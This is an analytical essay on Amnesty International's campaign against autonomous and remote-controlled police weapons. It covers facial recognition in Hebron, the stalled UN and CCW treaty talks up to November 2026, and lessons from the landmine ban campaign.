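An autonomous-weapons treaty would have changed nothing in Dallas, Gaza or Hebron. An operator who watches a video feed, understands the situation and can hold fire would probably meet even Amnesty's proposed duty to maintain meaningful human control. The hard cases are those in which operators see too little or approve whatever the software suggests. Amnesty raised this problem in 2015, questioning whether people had enough control over semi-autonomous weapons and whether victims of misuse had an effective remedy.

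Its demands on new police equipment apply however the weapon works:

- Police should define the operational need and the technical requirements first, and choose equipment that will reduce force and injury.
- An independent expert body should test the equipment rigorously, under a procedure set out in law. The tests should cover compatibility with the UN Basic Principles, the main human rights treaties, the Convention against Torture and the standards for treating prisoners.
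- Once the equipment is in use, the authorities should supervise it and keep evaluating its effects, including unwanted ones.

San Francisco's procedure met a small part of this. The supervisors voted because a California law requires elected bodies to approve police use of military equipment. The vote made the police explain publicly what they wanted the robots for, but politicians reacting to protests can't replace a technical test, which could have measured, for instance, how well an operator can see bystanders through the robot's camera before setting off a charge.

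Amnesty also campaigns for a separate Torture-Free Trade Treaty, which would ban trade in inherently abusive police equipment and control trade in items that police can misuse, such as tear gas and rubber bullets. The treaty would address much of the problem of remote-controlled weapons, because it would regulate munitions whether an officer or a drone delivers them. It would do less about the robots themselves, many of which also have harmless uses.

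Amnesty International asked other states to suspend all supplies of weapons and of military and security equipment to Israel. This could reduce the supply of foreign munitions and parts, but it would not directly stop the weapon in Hebron, which an Israeli company sold to the Israeli army. Controls on what other countries buy from Israel would be more relevant to that weapon. Human Rights Watch quoted Mona Shtaya of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, who argued that Israel tests tactics and software on Palestinians and that these "will be exported later on worldwide".

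### Does distance restrain force or encourage it?

Police argue that armed robots save officers' lives and give them time by keeping them at a distance. An operator in another room can wait, talk through a loudspeaker or let the suspect fire first. TechnoRobot advertised its RiotBot for operations in which the safety of officers "is not fully guaranteed". Brown defended the Dallas bombing on similar grounds.

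Amnesty feared that autonomous weapons would lead to more force by making operations cheaper and safer for officers. Only part of its argument applies to remote-controlled weapons, because a human operator can refuse an unlawful order, and investigators can identify who gave the order and who fired. The concern about cost and risk still applies, since it depends on officers' safety and not on who chooses the target.

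Amnesty also quoted Heyns's warning that "initial intentions are often cast aside" once a technology offers an advantage. Heyns was thinking of military drones, which armies first used only for surveillance. Police could also start arming their surveillance drones, since a camera drone that can lift a small load can carry a gas canister.

Both effects are plausible and can occur together. Robots may lead to fewer panicked shootings at close range and to more tear gas at protests, where officers were never in much danger. The Gaza drones fit the second pattern, since they let Israeli forces drop gas on the protest camps without approaching them. Researchers cannot tell from single incidents which effect is larger. They would have to compare how often police use force, and how many people they injure, in similar situations with and without robots.

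This suggests that different uses need different rules. The case for using a robot is strongest when an armed person threatens others and officers would otherwise have to approach that person. It is much weaker for crowd control, where a robot mainly makes it easier to use force on many people at once.

### The link to facial recognition and predictive policing

A remote-controlled weapon needs a person to pick out a target, but facial recognition could make it possible to do this without one. Amnesty campaigns for a complete ban on using the technology to identify people by searching for their faces in a database. Its report does not cover systems that only check whether someone matches their own passport photo.

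The main example in Amnesty's report is Red Wolf, a facial recognition system at checkpoints in Hebron. Cameras photograph Palestinians as they enter, and the software compares each face with a database that contains only Palestinians. Soldiers then let the person through, or hold them back for questioning or arrest. If a face is not in the database, the system adds it without the person's consent, and soldiers train the system by matching faces to identity cards. Amnesty based this account on field visits, interviews with residents and testimony from soldiers collected by Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans. When the report came out, the Israeli forces had not confirmed that they used facial recognition, and the government had not answered Amnesty's letter.

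Red Wolf and the Smart Shooter weapon seem to have been at the same checkpoint on Shuhada Street, but Amnesty does not report a link between them. In the testimony, a soldier still watches the screen. Amnesty thought that decisions about who may pass "could be carried out automatically", partly because five people suspected that facial recognition controlled the checkpoint. That concern about who gets through the turnstile is reasonable, but it is not evidence about the weapon.

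The software can still lead a person to use force. Soldiers also carry Blue Wolf, a phone app that identifies faces and can indicate whether to detain, arrest or release someone. A Palestinian activist told Amnesty that in June 2022 a soldier scanned his face, then handcuffed him, took him into an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. But elsewhere in the West Bank, soldiers who did not have the app with them pointed their weapons at Palestinians because they could not identify them, so removing the software would not necessarily make such encounters safer.

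A sensor system in Hebron, which Amnesty left outside the report's scope, is a closer parallel to an autonomous weapon. It alerts soldiers to movements or objects that its software classifies as unusual. One resident told the Washington Post that soldiers came after his daughter dropped a teaspoon from a balcony. The system determined where armed soldiers went, but they could see for themselves that the object was a teaspoon, a check that an autonomous weapon would remove.

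Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. It is further removed from the use of force because the forecasts do not select a person to shoot, but they can lead police to patrol the same neighbourhoods repeatedly, as Asaro warned. Amnesty's British section called for a ban on predictive policing in February 2025, mainly because police records reflect past discrimination.

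Amnesty's proposed bans on autonomous weapons and facial recognition would overlap only in part. The weapons treaty would prohibit a gun that fired on a facial match, even where facial recognition remained legal. A ban on facial recognition alone would not stop a weapon that fired at anything warm and moving.

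## Amnesty's advocacy at the United Nations and what came of it

Amnesty International has argued since 2015 that governments should not confine their talks on killer robots to the CCW, which focuses on warfare and decides by consensus. Amnesty first tried to bring human rights into the CCW talks and later supported talks elsewhere. Neither approach has produced a treaty, and in November 2026 a CCW review conference postponed the main decision until at least 2028.

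### A treaty about war

Article 1(2) of the CCW, which excludes policing, dates from December 2001, when the parties extended the treaty from wars between states to civil wars but no further. But Article 1(7), adopted at the same time, lets later protocols set a different scope, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could cover the police if no party objected. That is unlikely while the parties cannot agree to negotiate a protocol even for armies.

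Amnesty International also objected on practical grounds, because soldiers often do police work and weapons designed for war end up with police forces and criminals. At the first CCW meetings, most governments nevertheless treated autonomous weapons as purely military. Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa were among the few that acknowledged the importance of human rights law.

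In its 2015 briefing, Amnesty proposed an informal working group on human rights under the CCW, to bring human rights and arms control experts together. Amnesty also wanted the UN Human Rights Council to keep working on the subject, as Heyns had asked in 2014. The working group could have studied policing, but the CCW could not easily have made rules about it. The Council deals with policing and decides by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states.

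### From the first mandate to the failure of 2021

The coalition had its first success on 15 November 2013, seven months after its launch, when the CCW's parties accepted a French proposal to hold four days of informal talks the following May. Amnesty called this a significant development, although the mandate only allowed states to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies". A second meeting, lasting five days, followed in April 2015, when Amnesty published its briefing.

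In 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to all parties and is made up mostly of diplomats. By August 2018, when Amnesty called for a total ban, Austria, Brazil and Chile were proposing to negotiate a treaty. The United States and Russia were among the states that refused.

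Amnesty and the coalition put most of their public effort into the review conference of December 2021, for which they launched their petition. The conference only renewed the expert group for ten days of meetings in 2022 (GGE on LAWS, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). Amnesty then supported moving the talks to a forum where no single state could block them.

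### Costa Rica and the General Assembly

Costa Rica hosted the first large regional conference on autonomous weapons in February 2023. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, and Amnesty welcomed their call. The conference showed that states could reach a common position outside Geneva, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not sign it.

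The UN General Assembly was a more important alternative because all 193 UN members belong to it, it decides by vote, and its remit includes policing. Each autumn since 2023, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons, which then goes to a vote of the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary | Against in committee |
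|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due in December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has been broad from the start and has not grown, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General, for which Amnesty made a submission in 2024. The 2026 resolution called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to move to negotiations. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026.

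The 2023 resolution affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, as Amnesty had long argued. But its title refers only to "lethal" systems, not to less-lethal ones.

The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended. Amnesty's Patrick Wilcken used the occasion to argue for a binding treaty. The consultations had no power to negotiate one, and the resolutions that followed again left that task to the CCW.

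### How human rights dropped out of the expert text

Meanwhile the expert group was drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which the CCW's parties had told it in 2023 to agree on. The wording left open whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work from 2024. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties among them.

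The text became weaker as support for it grew. A draft from July 2026 still had a section of prohibitions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted to keep. On 4 September the group adopted a version with no agreed prohibitions beyond the general principles of humanitarian law. This version left out a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although the ban had wide support.

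Lena Rohrbach, who has worked for Amnesty's German section, described other losses in *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026). Delegates removed the explicit reference to human rights, a reference to ethical standards, and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or cut passages on applying existing law, including on when a software update should trigger a new legal review. Rohrbach blamed the American and Russian delegations.

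The adopted text still offers Amnesty some support. It calls on states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and make it possible to switch them off where feasible. It also calls for safeguards against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too readily, and states that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. These measures are meant to ensure compliance with humanitarian law. The human rights reference that was removed had been the text's explicit link to the law that governs policing, so Amnesty has less support in the text than it had a few months earlier.

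### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties had three proposals to consider when they met in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise with a 2028 deadline, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States wanted a non-binding text, which it said states could update easily and apply without waiting for ratification.

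| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Amnesty had campaigned for negotiations in the days before. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) quoted an Amnesty programme director, who said that autonomous weapons were no longer hypothetical and that "meaningful constraints need to be put in place now". Rohrbach wrote on the opening day that time might run out unless supporters of a ban turned the talks into real negotiations that week.

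On the first day, Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the agenda, according to Tariq Rauf, a former nuclear inspection official quoted in Deen's (2026) *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so delegates spent the week in informal meetings. Countries outside the CCW could not join the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest.

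By midweek the Stop Killer Robots coalition had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The majority was less firm than this count implies. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting a protocol or willing to accept one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

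Magnus Løvold, who covered the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert, traced how the mandate shrank in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026):

- By Thursday evening, the key parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant.
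- During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the last three words.
- By 3.30 a.m., both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

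Russia and the United States both opposed a commitment to binding rules. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States preferred a non-binding text, which would have made a treaty mandate hard to get even without Russia's objections.

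### What the new mandate means

The mandate runs for two years. The expert group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the CCW's parties in 2028. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), the group must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group needs consensus to make that recommendation, and the parties would need consensus to adopt a protocol.

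Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. This has some basis. The 2021 conference asked the group for "possible measures" and the 2023 mandate asked for "elements of an instrument", but the group must now write the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the September text as a starting point.

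But Russia and the United States keep their veto under the new mandate, which covers how humanitarian law applies and whether states need to develop it further. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Van Rooijen, speaking for the coalition that Amnesty helps to run, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". No group of states has since launched a separate treaty process. Rauf expects supporters of a treaty to wait to see what the CCW produces by 2028.

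### The 2015 proposals eleven years later

Most of what Amnesty asked for in its briefing has not happened.

| Proposal in 2015 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ban on autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones | Not met; states have not begun negotiations |
| Failing that, a moratorium on both kinds | Not met |
| Attention to human rights law in the CCW | Met for a time; the expert group removed the explicit reference in September 2026 |
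| A CCW working group on human rights | Not met |
| Work by the Human Rights Council and other UN bodies | Partly met, mostly on military uses |
| Independent reviews of any autonomous weapons that states do not ban | Not met; the expert group could not even agree on when to repeat a review |

Amnesty had a partial success in October 2022, when the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 51/22 and commissioned a study from its advisory committee. The resolution concerns new technologies "in the military domain", so it brought human rights law into the discussion of armies but did not take up Amnesty's argument about the police. The UN's clearest statement on policing is still the 2020 comment on assemblies by the Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts. In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also called for a treaty.

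### How much of this was Amnesty's doing

Amnesty deserves only a small share of the credit for getting the talks started. France proposed the 2013 mandate, Heyns had put the issue before the Human Rights Council that May, and Human Rights Watch was coordinating the coalition. The six states that spoke up for human rights law did so in 2013 and 2014, before Amnesty published its briefing. Amnesty's earlier lobbying may have influenced them, but Heyns and Human Rights Watch were making the same case.

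Governments and the ICRC did most of the later work too. The ICRC proposed the two-tier approach in 2021, before Amnesty adopted it. Costa Rica organised the regional conference, Austria led the resolutions, and the Netherlands, Brazil and Peru advanced the CCW text. It is hard to name a government that changed its position because of Amnesty.

Amnesty's influence is easier to see inside the coalition. Amnesty brought national sections that could lobby in many capitals, and its policing argument gave the coalition a reason to seek rules that apply outside war. Other members also made that argument, so the coalition might have reached the same position without Amnesty. Governments have mostly ignored the policing argument, which suggests that Amnesty has influenced the campaign more than the negotiations.

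### Lessons from the landmine campaign

*How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a 2021 article in the journal Contemporary Security Policy, criticised the coalition for copying earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns each targeted a recognisable type of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that many weapons can have. The article suggested putting less emphasis on banning a weapon and more on requiring human control.

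The coalition and Amnesty have since moved toward a two-tier treaty, which addresses much of the criticism about definitions. It also makes the campaign harder to explain to the public than a simple message like "ban landmines".

Landmines also had many visible victims and limited military value by the 1990s. Autonomous weapons had few known victims in 2013, and armies now expect a great deal from them. The difference in victims is shrinking. Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference that autonomous weapons "are not weapons of the future". The difference in military value has probably grown, because the drone war in Ukraine has convinced many governments that they need more autonomy in their weapons.

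### Whether to leave the CCW

The landmine campaign succeeded only after its supporters moved negotiations outside the CCW. The convention's parties agreed on weak rules for mines in May 1996. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban in December 1997. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007, after the CCW failed to act, and states adopted a treaty 15 months later. In November 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, cited that pace when she rejected the American proposal for five more years of talks.

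Amnesty has a further reason to leave. States that join the landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, so the ban applies to their police as well as their armies. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same wording. It would still need support from governments that have thought about these weapons almost entirely in terms of war, and it would not cover remote-controlled police weapons.

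The main argument for staying is that a treaty binds only the states that join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that a treaty without them would restrict Japan without limiting its neighbours' weapons. Supporters reply that such treaties create a stigma that also influences states outside them, but fear of a neighbour can outweigh that stigma. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

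The General Assembly offers a middle course, and Amnesty has used it before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, for which Amnesty had campaigned for years. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. However, states had already fully negotiated that treaty before the vote, and they have not yet begun negotiating one on autonomous weapons.

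Governments concerned only with warfare would lose two years by waiting until 2028, but the wait might still bring the major powers into an agreement. Amnesty has less to gain from waiting, because even a successful CCW protocol would probably not cover the police.
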